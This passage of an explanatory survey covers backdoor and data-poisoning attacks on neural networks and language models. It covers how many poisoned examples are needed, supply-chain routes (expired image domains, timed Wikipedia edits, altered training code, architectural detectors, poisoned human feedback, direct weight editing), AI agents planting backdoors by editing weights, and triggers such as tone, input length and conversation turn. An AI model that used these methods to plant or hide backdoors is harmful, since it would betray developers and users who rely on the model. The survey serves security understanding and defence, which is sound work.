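Souly and colleagues next tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They continued the pretraining of Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint saved halfway through, instead of training from scratch. They varied the poisoning rate between 0.1% and 5%, and again the success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

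The one exception was that the model needed more poisoned examples in total when they made up a large part of a batch, the set of examples used for a single weight change. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive weight changes to learn the backdoor, so packing many poisoned examples into one batch wastes some of them. An attacker whose documents are scattered over a huge dataset wouldn't have this problem.

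They also started from three different points in Pythia's training, the last after four times as much clean data as the first. Each time, about four batches of 1,024 examples, all poisoned, were enough, which is about 4,100 examples in total. The figure of 250 therefore doesn't hold in every setting, even within this paper, although such dense batches use poisoned data inefficiently.

When training continued on clean text alone, the success rate fell slowly. The speed of the decline depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in, even though all the mixtures had reached nearly 100% at first. This is one clear difference between real networks and the toy model, in which clean data can't weaken the backdoor.

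For fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B, a public model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples required. They fitted a formula to the results, in which n is the size of the dataset and m is the number of poisoned examples:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^m)

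By this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. According to the paper, many other formulas would fit about as well.

They repeated the German experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The step size mattered much more than the dataset size. Making it 16 times larger reduced the number of poisoned examples required from 90 to 20. In the toy model, the number would have fallen by a factor of 16, which is the right direction but too large an effect.

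The order of the data also mattered. When the poisoned examples were spread evenly, as few as 20 could have some effect on Llama. When all 20 came after the clean data, they had none, though 100 or more at the end worked well. More were needed at the end after 10,000 clean examples than after 1,000. Clean fine-tuning seems to make the backdoor harder to learn afterwards, and Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this. The claim that clean data doesn't matter therefore holds best when the poisoned examples are scattered at random, which is also the easiest arrangement for an attacker to achieve.

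### When 250 examples are not enough

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that writing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data, and that the largest model in the pretraining experiments was far smaller than the leading models. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data, and experiments from 2026 suggest that they often do.

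*SilentCall* (2026) studies backdoors in agents (language models that can use other programs). These backdoors make an agent call a program without the user's knowledge. The paper's 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters confirm that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even in datasets so small that 750 would have been almost half of the data. This is good evidence that a high share can't make up for a low number, but weaker evidence that the amount of clean data is irrelevant, because that amount varied only fourfold.

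In these runs, the clean data also helped limit the misbehavior to inputs with the trigger. When there was at least as much clean data as poisoned data, 31 of the 36 successfully backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of inputs without the trigger. With too little clean data, a model may learn to misbehave all the time. The toy model can't show this, because its other weights are fixed.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor, planted during pretraining, which makes an agent run a command to download and start the attacker's program. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, used clean data to turn them into agents, and counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. The table compares their results for one kind of trigger, a rare string of characters, with those of the other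 experiments.

| Experiment | Target behaviour | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | gibberish | 100 | failed |
| | | 250 | worked at every model size |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo | answering in German | 50 to 90 | success rate above 80% |
| *SilentCall*, fine-tuning | hidden use of a program | under 750 | success rate never reached 90% |
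| | | about 1,000 or more | success rate often reached 90% |
| Hu and colleagues, pretraining | running the attacker's command | 2,500 | success on 1.4% of prompts |
| | | about 50,000 | success on 0.8% of prompts |
| | | about 500,000 | success on 20% of prompts |

Hu and colleagues trained only one model for each figure, and they attribute the slightly higher result for the smallest number to chance. Their backdoor also went through three stages of clean training before they measured it, whereas Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor straight after pretraining. The low success rates could therefore mean that the models never learned the behaviour well, or that they later lost it. Either way, the backdoor rarely worked in the finished agent, even with ten times the 250 documents.

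All the models in these experiments trained on the same amount of text, so the results also help show the effect of model size. With 0.1% of the text poisoned and an ordinary file path as the trigger, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for 1.7 billion and 92.7% for 4 billion. The larger models were more vulnerable to the same data, which fits the possibility that larger models made up for the diluting effect of more clean text in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

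*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested rules for what counts as a trigger, ranging in complexity from a single token to level 10 on its scale. After 10,000 poisoned examples, some models had not learned the level 9 rule well enough, and most had not learned the level 10 rule well enough. An attacker who wants a trigger that nobody can set off by accident may therefore need much more poisoned data.

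A backdoor attack's success depends on which examples are poisoned as well as how many. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) changed only which examples carried the trigger, keeping the model, clean data, trigger, target behaviour and number of poisoned examples the same. Across three settings, the success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. Most experiments pick these examples at random, so their results may understate what a careful attacker could do with the same number.

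The form of the poisoned text can matter just as much. Hu and colleagues compared documents that show a model carrying out the behaviour in a conversation with documents that state the rule in ordinary prose. In the largest model, with the file-path trigger and the same share of poisoned text, the attack succeeded on 3.2% of prompts with the conversations and 92.7% with the prose statements. Hu and colleagues suggest that later clean training overwrites a pattern of response more easily than a fact the model has learned.

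## Where in a model's supply chain can the backdoor be injected?

Souly and colleagues mixed poisoned documents into training data that they controlled. A real attacker has to get such documents into someone else's data or tamper with another part of the supply chain. Few developers make every part of a model themselves. They may take text and pictures from strangers' websites, training code from public libraries and initial weights from another company, and they may pay outside workers to judge the model's answers.

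### Pictures at expired addresses

The largest public image datasets are lists of links. LAION-400M, for example, contains about 400 million web addresses, each with a caption, and anyone who wants to train on it has to download the pictures. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) describe an attack on such datasets that they call split-view poisoning. When a website's domain name expires, an attacker can buy it and put a different picture at the old address. Developers who later download the dataset get the attacker's picture instead of the one the dataset's compilers saw.

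By one estimate, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, for $60 in 2022. The dataset is a list of image addresses and captions, so the attacker can't change the captions, but can choose addresses whose captions already name the target. Carlini and Terzis's *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) suggests that this is more than enough. In its experiment, 300 poisoned pictures among 3 million created a backdoor in a model that learns from captioned images.

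Carlini and colleagues describe a second attack, on text. Developers usually get Wikipedia's articles from snapshots that the site publishes on a regular schedule. An attacker who can predict when the snapshot will reach an article can edit that article a few minutes earlier. Volunteers may soon undo the edit, but the snapshot keeps it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison about 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles.

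Both attacks get around checks that people carry out. The list's compilers looked at the pictures before the attacker changed them, and Wikipedia's volunteers correct the article after the snapshot has been taken. A list could include a hash of every picture so that downloaders could reject any that had changed, though this would also exclude pictures that a website had only resized. Wikipedia could delay its snapshots until volunteers had had time to undo bad edits. Neither remedy helps with text that a developer collects directly from the open web, because there is no earlier version to compare it with.

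Clean training after pretraining may not remove a backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, only the pretraining text was poisoned, and the largest model still ran the attacker's command after later clean training.

### Poisoned examples with correct labels

A stop sign labelled "speed limit" gets into the training data only if nobody checks it. Turner and colleagues wanted poisoned pictures that would survive an inspection. Simply adding the trigger to correctly labelled pictures of the target class hardly works, because the network can already recognise those pictures without the trigger, so learning it helps little.

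In the toy model from the previous section, each poisoned example raises the trigger's weight by 0.2 × (1 − predicted probability of the target label). For a stop sign mislabelled as a speed-limit sign, that probability starts at about 2%, so the first step is almost 0.2. For a correctly labelled speed-limit sign that the classifier already recognises with 98% confidence, the step is 0.004, about fifty times smaller.

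Turner and colleagues therefore made the pictures harder to recognise before adding the trigger. One of their methods uses a generative network to blend each picture slightly with one from another class. The other, which worked better, makes small adversarial changes, calculated on a separate network that the attacker has trained. A person sees a somewhat distorted picture with the right label. The usual features are less useful to the victim's network, so it relies more on the trigger. In the toy model, lowering the classifier's confidence from 98% to 50% would increase the step from 0.004 to 0.1.

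Once the model is in use, the attacker adds the trigger to an ordinary picture of any class, as in *BadNets*. An inspector who compares the training pictures with their labels would find no mismatch, but could still notice the distortion or the trigger.

*Poison Frogs!* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) also uses correctly labelled poison, but it is a targeted poisoning attack, with no trigger. The attacker chooses one particular picture t that the model should get wrong, and a picture b from the class it should end up in. The attacker then searches for a poisoned picture p that minimises

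‖g(p) − g(t)‖² + c × ‖p − b‖²

where g(x) stands for the features that the network computes from a picture just before its last layer, and c is a positive number. The second term keeps p looking like b to a person. The first makes its features resemble those of t. Training on p, with the correct label for b, moves the boundary between the classes so that t falls on the wrong side. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained only a network's last layer, a single poisoned picture was enough.

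### A few lines in the training code

An attacker can inject a backdoor through training code that the developer didn't write, even if the developer trusts every training example. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) describes an attacker who alters the loss calculation in a public code library. The attack is called "blind" because the attacker never sees the victim's data, the training or the finished model.

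For each batch of training examples, the altered code copies the inputs, adds the trigger to the copies and gives them the target label. It then calculates

total loss = a × loss on the clean batch + b × loss on the triggered copies

The ratio b/a corresponds to λ in the formula for the attacker's two aims. A dishonest trainer can try several values of λ and keep the best one, but a blind attacker cannot. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov solved this with an existing method for balancing several goals, which recalculates a and b during training so that each change to the weights serves both tasks.

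Backdoors planted this way can do more than change a label. In one experiment, a model that counted the people in a photograph identified individuals instead when the trigger was present.

Inspecting the dataset does not reveal the attack, because the triggered copies exist only in the computer's memory and disappear after each step. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that the altered code also passes the automated tests in machine-learning libraries, which mostly check that the code runs and produces outputs of the right size. The extra calculations slow training, but the attacker can delay them until the model is almost trained. A careful reader of the code could still find the added lines. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest recording the sequence of operations in honest training and comparing later runs with it.

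### A detector built into the architecture

Gu and colleagues ruled out changes to the architecture because a user who had specified it would notice. But many users don't specify the architecture. They download a model together with the code that defines its layers, and some popular models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, only work if the user's computer runs the code that comes with them.

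Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, attach a tiny second network to a finished one and leave all the original weights as they were. It has 32 neurons and looks only at a square of 4 × 4 pixels. They trained it to recognise 4,368 patterns of dark and bright pixels, each of which can have its own target label, and to output only zeros for anything else. A final layer combines the two networks:

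combined output = α × output of the added network + (1 − α) × output of the original network

with α between 0.5 and 1. Suppose α is 0.7. If the trigger is present, the added network gives its label a full 1, which counts for 0.7, and no other label can get more than 0.3 from the original network. Without the trigger, the added network contributes nothing. The original network's favourite label might fall from 0.9 to 0.27, but it is still ahead of the others. Such low probabilities would look odd to a user, so Tang and colleagues rescale them.

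The attack succeeded every time in experiments and didn't reduce accuracy on the original task. It needs neither training data nor retraining of the original model. But anyone who lists the model's layers will see the extra ones, and copying the original weights into a clean version of the architecture removes the backdoor.

Retraining the model from scratch would also remove the backdoor, because this replaces all the weights, including those of the 32 added neurons. Retraining on clean data would likewise remove a backdoor that came from poisoned data. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) describes a backdoor that survives retraining from scratch, even on clean data. Its detector has no trainable weights, only fixed operations that networks normally contain, such as averaging over small areas. These are arranged so that the result is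 large only if bright and dark pixels alternate as on a checkerboard. A direct connection carries this result from the input to the later layers.

On ordinary pictures the detector's output is close to zero, so it barely affects training. When a checkerboard appears, the output becomes large enough to overwhelm the features the network has learned. The victim can supply clean data, random initial weights and an untampered training program, and the finished model will still contain the backdoor. The attacker has less control over the outcome, however, because someone who publishes an architecture for others to train doesn't know what the labels will be. It is therefore easier to cause a wrong answer than a particular one.

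People may not be good at spotting architectural backdoors by reading the architecture's definition, though that is the natural check. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) extended the attack to arbitrary triggers and included a study in which machine-learning developers looked at model definitions. The developers recognised the suspicious parts as backdoors in only 37% of cases.

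### Judges who prefer the wrong answer

After pretraining, developers train language models further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. In a common method, people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

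The people who make these comparisons are often contractors. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) assumes that one of them is malicious. The attacker writes harmful requests, adds a secret trigger to each, and marks the harmful answer as the better one. The attacker wants the model to accept any harmful request that contains the trigger, including requests that never appeared in the poisoned data. In most earlier attacks the trigger produced one fixed answer, but here it stops the model from refusing harmful requests in general.

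Rando and Tramèr found that the reward model is easy to corrupt. Without poisoning, it identified the harmful answer about 75% of the time. With 0.5% of the comparisons poisoned, this fell to 44% when the trigger was present. The language model, which learns only indirectly from the comparisons, was much harder to corrupt. In models with up to 13 billion parameters, the backdoor worked reliably only when the attacker poisoned about 5% of the data.

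That is a lot for one contractor to supply. If 50 people divided the work equally, each would supply 2%, so three would have to conspire. Some developers use newer training methods that leave out the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, which may make the attack easier. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) reports that poisoning 0.5% of the data can be enough with such a method.

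A reviewer who reads the poisoned comparisons would see that the choice is wrong, but in a large collection many honest choices also look wrong because people disagree or get careless. The reward model's 75% accuracy without any attack gives an idea of how noisy the comparisons are.

Developers also fine-tune agents on recordings of a model carrying out tasks with websites and other programs. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes tests of three ways to backdoor an agent. The most direct is to add poisoned examples to an open dataset that developers use for fine-tuning. The research paper behind it, *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025), also covers an attacker who never touches the dataset but plants instructions on web pages that an agent visits while the developer is recording it. The recordings then contain the bad behaviour.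 With 2% of the recordings poisoned, an agent leaked confidential information more than 80% of the time when the trigger was present.

### Editing the finished weights

The Purdue attack of 2018 showed that someone with only a finished model can add a backdoor by retraining part of it. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) showed that an attacker can also add one by setting the weights directly, without any training.

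This method relies on neurons that the network hardly uses. The attacker silences neurons one at a time, measures the accuracy on about 100 pictures, and notes which neurons make no difference. From these, the attacker picks the ones whose values differ most between clean and triggered pictures, and increases the weights leading into them until the two sets of values barely overlap. Finally, the attacker strengthens the connections from these neurons to the target label. In networks that use small image filters, the attacker also replaces a few filters with copies of the trigger pattern, since a filter responds most strongly to a patch that looks like itself.

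The result resembles a small logic circuit inside the network. Suppose two neurons each output 1 when they detect their part of the trigger and 0 otherwise. A third neuron that adds the two values, subtracts 1.5 and sets negative results to zero is active only if both parts are present. Hong and colleagues argue that an attacker could in principle build any behaviour from such pieces.

Hong and colleagues tested this attack on four image tasks, including handwritten digits and celebrities' faces. It succeeded on at least 96% of triggered pictures, and accuracy on clean ones fell by no more than about 3 percentage points. No audit of the training data or code could have found these backdoors, because both were clean. Hong and colleagues suggest that companies that train models for others should supply a cryptographic proof that they ran the agreed training. This would expose a trainer who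 edited the weights afterwards, but not one who trained as promised on poisoned data.

Hong and colleagues tested only image classifiers, but Li, Li and colleagues have since backdoored language models by editing their weights too, in *BadEdit* (2024). Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that changing fewer than ten neurons can backdoor a capable agent. The technique, called Lazarus, uses neurons that are almost never active in ordinary operation. It involves no retraining, and the trigger makes the agent execute the attacker's command, according to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). Advanced AI agents can find the unusual weights. One of them, Claude Code, found most of the edits, according to 송's *MS, 휴면 뉴런 10개 미만 조작해 AI를 잠복 에이전트로…클로드 코드가 대부분 찾았다* (2026).

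AI agents can also edit a model's weights to insert a backdoor. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly*, describes *TrojanMaxxing*, a paper from Purdue and Stony Brook universities. The researchers told two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, what a backdoor should do. The agents inspected the weights of five public models that process images and text, chose which weights to change, and designed a trigger too faint for people to see. Some of the backdoors worked every time. The smallest edit changed 0.0003% of the weights, which would be about 9,000 weights in a model with 3 billion. Each backdoor cost less than $30.

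An attacker can also put the backdoor in an adapter, a small file of changes that a user applies to the original model's weights. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, calls adapters the dominant format for sharing fine-tuned language models. Lelle backdoored one by poisoning a small share of its training data, and its ordinary performance held up. Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, used an adapter to backdoor each of five public models with different architectures. The models inserted malicious code when working on particular software projects and otherwise behaved normally. Checking the original model's hash won't reveal the backdoor, because the adapter is a separate file.

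### What each check can find

A developer can examine the data, the code or the downloaded file, and each check covers only some of the routes.

| Where the backdoor gets in | Inspecting the training data | Reviewing the code | Comparing the download with the publisher's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled examples | can find it | no | no |
| Correctly labelled examples | only if the trigger or distortion is visible | no | no |
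| Preference comparisons | can find it, among many honest mistakes | no | no |
| Training code | no | can find it | no |
| Architecture | no | can find it | no |
| Weights, edited by the publisher | no | no | no |
| Weights, edited by someone else after publication | no | no | can find it |

A user who downloads a finished model from a dishonest publisher is in the weakest position. The training data and code are often unavailable, and checking the file against the publisher's hash can't rule out a backdoor the publisher inserted. Since nobody can yet work out a model's behaviour from its weights, *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the software-security company Semgrep, calls for independent auditors to examine how developers select data and train their models.

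### What has happened outside research

Criminals attack people through shared models, but in the known cases they have used ordinary malware. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this malware from a backdoor. A model file can contain a program that runs as soon as someone loads the file, and an antivirus scanner may catch it. A backdoored model has learned to behave differently when its input contains the trigger, so there is no such program for a scanner to find.

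Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* points out that people routinely download pretrained models and few question what is inside. Hive Security, a security blog, describes a fake model page that installed a program for stealing browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and access keys. The same account had uploaded six more such pages in April 2026. The word "backdoor" appears in reports on both malicious files and backdoored networks, so the two are easy to confuse.

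Attackers have also gained access that they could have used to inject a backdoor. The Next Web (2026) reports that someone compromised PyTorch Lightning, a widely used library for training neural networks, for 42 minutes in the spring of 2026. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's blind attack assumes this kind of access, but the intruder used it to steal passwords. In 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern for sabotaging the training of its models, but the company did not describe a hidden trigger.

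The public evidence for learned backdoors consists of demonstrations. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) explains how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make a coding agent run an attacker's code. Like Pogorelec's account of Lazarus, the paper concerns agents that can execute commands, so the target behaviour does damage directly instead of producing a wrong label.

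Another demonstration became widely known in July 2026. Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep, poisoned a public model, according to TechNews 科技新報's *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). It took about an hour and cost less than $100, according to Priyadarshini (2026), in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. Such backdoors could let an attacker run code remotely or steal confidential data, according to *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*. The cost covers only altering the model. A real attacker would also have to persuade people to use it, which could be harder.

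PoisonGPT was a demonstration, though it is sometimes mistaken for a real attack. In 2023 the company Mithril Security edited a public language model to give a false answer to one question about history, then uploaded it under a name that resembled the original developer's. The edited model had no secret trigger, because anyone who asked the question got the false answer.

Semgrep wrote in July 2026 that no public evidence shows anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. The newsletter siliconsandstudio says nobody has publicly established a hidden backdoor in any named Chinese open-weight model, though people often suspect these models. According to 송, Microsoft's researchers had not seen anyone use Lazarus in a real attack either.

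The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none has taken place. Banerjee, writing about the sabotage of AI systems, notes that victims don't like to admit a breach and attackers have no reason to advertise one, so the most successful operations may never become public. Backdoors are even harder to discover because a backdoored model passes ordinary tests and may misbehave only once, for one victim. Even then, the victim could mistake the result for an error that a clean model could make.

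Another, more reassuring explanation is that simpler attacks are probably good enough for most criminals. A thief who wants passwords can get them with a malicious file, which works as soon as the victim opens it. A learned backdoor takes more effort, and it works only if the victim deploys the model and the trigger later reaches it. It makes more sense for an attacker who can wait, or who wants to influence a model inside an organisation that already scans its files for malware.

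## What can serve as a trigger, and who sets it off?

In most attacks described so far, the attacker added a trigger, such as a sticker or a pair of glasses, to an input. But a trigger can be almost anything a model can detect, including the tone of a message or the length of a conversation, and some of these triggers don't require the attacker to be present.

### From a fixed patch to a pattern for each image

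The simplest trigger is a fixed patch that works on any image. Reese and colleagues also describe patches that work only on one class of object, only in one part of it, or only in one colour. To teach a network such a condition, the trainer puts the patch on some images where it should have no effect and keeps their correct labels. Otherwise the network may learn to respond to the patch even when the condition isn't met. Some of the programme's triggers changed the colours of the whole image, as a sepia filter does, so there was no small suspicious area for a defender to find.

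A fixed patch still gives defenders a single pattern to search for. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, gave every image its own trigger instead. A second network, the generator, looks at an image and produces a pattern for it. The attacker trains the generator and the classifier together, using each training image in one of three ways:

- unchanged, with its correct label (80% of the time)
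- with its own pattern and the target label (10%)
- with a pattern made for a different image and its correct label (10%)

The mismatched patterns teach the classifier to check that a pattern belongs to the image. An extra term in the loss discourages the generator from giving every image the same pattern:

diversity loss = ‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

where g(x) is the pattern for image x. The loss is large when two different images get nearly the same pattern.

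When Nguyen and Tran left out the mismatched patterns, a pattern made for one image worked on almost any other. When they left out only the diversity loss, the generator gave every image the same pattern. The classifier then had to give identical inputs two different labels, and its accuracy stayed at 10%, no better than guessing. When they included both, the attack succeeded on 99.3% of CIFAR-10 images with the pattern made for them. The classifier correctly labelled 94.7% of clean images, but only 88.2% of images with a mismatched pattern.

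This attacker needs the generator and the exact image before the classifier receives it. Someone who uploads image files can have both, but someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can't have the image, because the car hasn't taken the photograph yet.

### Real objects in front of a camera

Wenger and colleagues tested triggers that a person can wear. They took 3,205 phone photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, and 2,670 of these showed one of seven trigger objects. They trained three standard networks with 25% of the data poisoned, using each volunteer in turn as the target label.

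| Trigger | Success, VGG16 | Success, DenseNet | Success, ResNet50 | Lowest clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% | 99% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% | 94% |
| Coloured dots | 100% | 96% | 98% | 90% |
| Face tattoos (two designs) | 99% | 95% | 99% | 90% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% | 94% |
| Earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% | 63% |

The success rates seem to include photographs of the target person, since networks without a backdoor scored 10%. Excluding them would lower the rate for earrings from 69% to about 66%.

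The earrings failed as a trigger because they were not on the face. When Wenger and colleagues moved them onto the face, the success rate in VGG16 rose to 99%. Moving the sunglasses off the face lowered their success rate from 99% to 81%, and moving the bandana off lowered its rate from 98% to 72%. The earrings' position may also explain the loss of clean accuracy. If a network does not detect the earrings, the poisoned photographs are effectively ordinary pictures of one person labeled with another person's name.

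Poor image quality was less of an obstacle. Wenger and colleagues blurred and compressed the test photographs and added noise to them. The sunglasses and bandana kept working even when the network had begun to misidentify people without a trigger. Some of the smaller triggers became less effective as accuracy on trigger-free photographs fell.

Wenger and colleagues also tried a weaker attacker, who could poison the photographs of only 10 of the 75 people in the training data. Sunglasses still worked every time, but the success rate of white tape fell to 68%. In another test, real sunglasses and bandanas triggered a backdoor that the network had learned from digitally edited photographs. Chen and colleagues had found that edited photographs were not enough to make their glasses work as a trigger. The amount of poison may explain the difference, because Wenger and colleagues needed to poison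 15% to 25% of the training data, while Chen and colleagues added about 200 images to some 600,000.

A trigger can be a feature or a behaviour as well as an object. *FaceHack* (2020) uses facial characteristics, which are spread over the face instead of confined to one patch. *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (2023) attacks models that predict where nearby vehicles will go, and uses another car's position or braking as the trigger. The models had difficulty learning patterns that unfold over time. With 10% of the data poisoned, predictions made when the braking trigger was present were on average more than 6.4 metres from the attacker's intended path, only about 2 metres closer than without any training on the trigger.

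### Words and tone

For a language model, the trigger can be a short phrase. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but agrees with the user if a certain phrase comes before the question. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies Gaperon, a family of models whose makers planted harmless backdoors in them. Trigger words make these models switch from English to another language, with a success rate of up to 99%.

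A trigger can also be a way of writing. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, had a language model rewrite instructions in an emotional tone, such as an angry one, while keeping their meaning. They poisoned 1% of the fine-tuning data with these rewrites, which came to 364 examples in one experiment. The attack succeeded at least 98% of the time on the four main models. When they rewrote the emotional instructions in a neutral tone, the success rate fell to 0%.

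When capital letters, repeated punctuation and emoji were removed from the emotional text, the attack still worked 93.1% of the time on average, so the models had learned more than these features. But adding all three to neutral text triggered the backdoor 45.3% of the time, so an excited customer who writes this way could set it off by accident.

### The shape of a conversation

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used the length of the input as the trigger. A language model must track the order of its tokens, which also gives it information about length. As few as 90 poisoned examples produced an average attack success rate of 91.4%.

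Wen and colleagues found that the model was responding to the distances between tokens, as given by the position numbers it receives with them. They altered these numbers in short texts and left the texts themselves unchanged. Adding the same amount to every number had no effect. Doubling the distances raised the rate of target answers from 24.2%, which is how often the target label is correct, to 81.7%, and tripling them raised it to 100%.

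In *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, Lu, He and colleagues (2026) made models misbehave from their ninth reply onwards. The attacker tampers with the code that calculates the loss, as in the blind attack by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov. Across four models, the attack succeeded on 98.1% of the later replies and almost never affected the first eight. Conversation length didn't explain the difference. In one model, the backdoor worked at the ninth reply in conversations of about 1,800 and 3,900 tokens, but not at the eighth reply in one of about 3,800. The model detects the turn from the markers that a chat system puts around each message. Replacing the usual format with a different one reduced the success rate to 4.6%.

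In *The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the trigger is a word in the model's own earlier answer. The attacker asks a harmless question whose answer is likely to contain that word, then makes a harmful request. The model normally refuses such requests, but complies if its previous answer contains the word. The training data pairs each such conversation with a nearly identical one in which the word is missing and the model refuses.

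Once the word had appeared, the attack succeeded between 83.8% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the poisoning rate. But the models produced the word in response to only 22% to 65% of the harmless questions, so many attempts would have failed before the harmful request. Zhang and colleagues chose these questions to get enough failures for comparison, and report that with better questions the word appears almost every time. They tested only conversations in which the harmful request came immediately after the answer containing the word.

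*Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026), by Imu, Nahid and colleagues, describes a backdoor whose effect worsens over a conversation. As trigger words accumulate, the model first leaves steps out of its reasoning, then makes errors in the reasoning but still gives the right answer, and finally gets the answer wrong too. A program outside the model counts the trigger words and adds a hidden token to the input, so the attacker also has to tamper with the software around the model, as in Geigel's attack.

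### Why no trigger is ideal

An attacker wants a trigger that the model learns easily, that people don't notice and that rarely occurs by accident. Unusual patterns rarely occur by accident, and Flynn and colleagues showed that they are easier for models to learn, but people also notice them. In text, Reese and colleagues found that random words made precise triggers but looked out of place. Common phrases were less noticeable, but they also appeared in ordinary messages.

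One compromise is to use a combination of ordinary words as the trigger. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), single-word triggers caused false activations on 0.8% to 1.2% of ordinary requests. With two-word triggers, the rate fell to 0.2% to 0.3% and the attack became more reliable. Even a 0.2% rate would mean 2,000 accidental data leaks in a million ordinary requests, which someone would probably notice.

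Zhang and colleagues looked for a trigger word that was uncommon but easy to bring up. Very rare words were hard to elicit without asking suspicious questions, so they chose one that fits several subjects, including volcanoes and bank accounts. It appeared in 0.02% to 0.19% of exchanges in three collections of conversations. It would activate the backdoor by accident even less often, because it has no effect unless a harmful request follows.

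### Near-trigger tests

A near-trigger test uses inputs that resemble the trigger but should not activate the backdoor, much like the wrong-key measurement by Chen and colleagues. *BELT* (2023) calls an altered trigger that still works a "fuzzy" trigger, and measures a backdoor's precision by how much the trigger can be altered and still work.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, applied such tests to models that an AI agent had backdoored by editing their weights. The models judge whether reviews are positive or negative, and a rare symbol after a positive review should make them answer "negative". The near-triggers included the same symbol inside the review, doubled, or followed by a full stop. For each of these, and separately for positive and negative reviews, they calculated

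leakage = error rate after the edit − error rate before it

and reported the largest value. Measuring the two classes separately matters because their changes can cancel out. If the edit makes 5% more of the positive reviews wrong and 5% more of the negative ones right, overall accuracy stays the same when the classes are equally large.

On average, the attack succeeded 99.2% of the time and the largest leakage was 3.7 percentage points. But one model had a leakage of 11 points, and 17 points on a different kind of review, even though the two standard measurements showed no problem, with a success rate of 100% and slightly better clean accuracy than before.

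Other near-trigger tests show what a model has learned to respond to. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026), a robot misbehaves when its instructions contain a word in brackets and the robot is in a certain state. In that state, the trained word worked 67% of the time. Ordinary phrases with the same meaning never worked, but two unrelated words in the same kind of brackets worked 48% and 32% of the time, so the model had learned the format more than the meaning. Lelle found that a trigger resembling a reference to an internet standard also made the model respond to similar references, while another trigger worked only in close variants.

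Some backdoors barely depend on their triggers. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) compares nine trigger phrases. The best resembled standard prompt instructions and produced the target behaviour 94% to 95% of the time when present and 0% to 18% when absent. When the triggers were common medical phrases, the model misbehaved on 28% to 29% of inputs that lacked them, almost as often as a model trained to misbehave without a trigger (32%).

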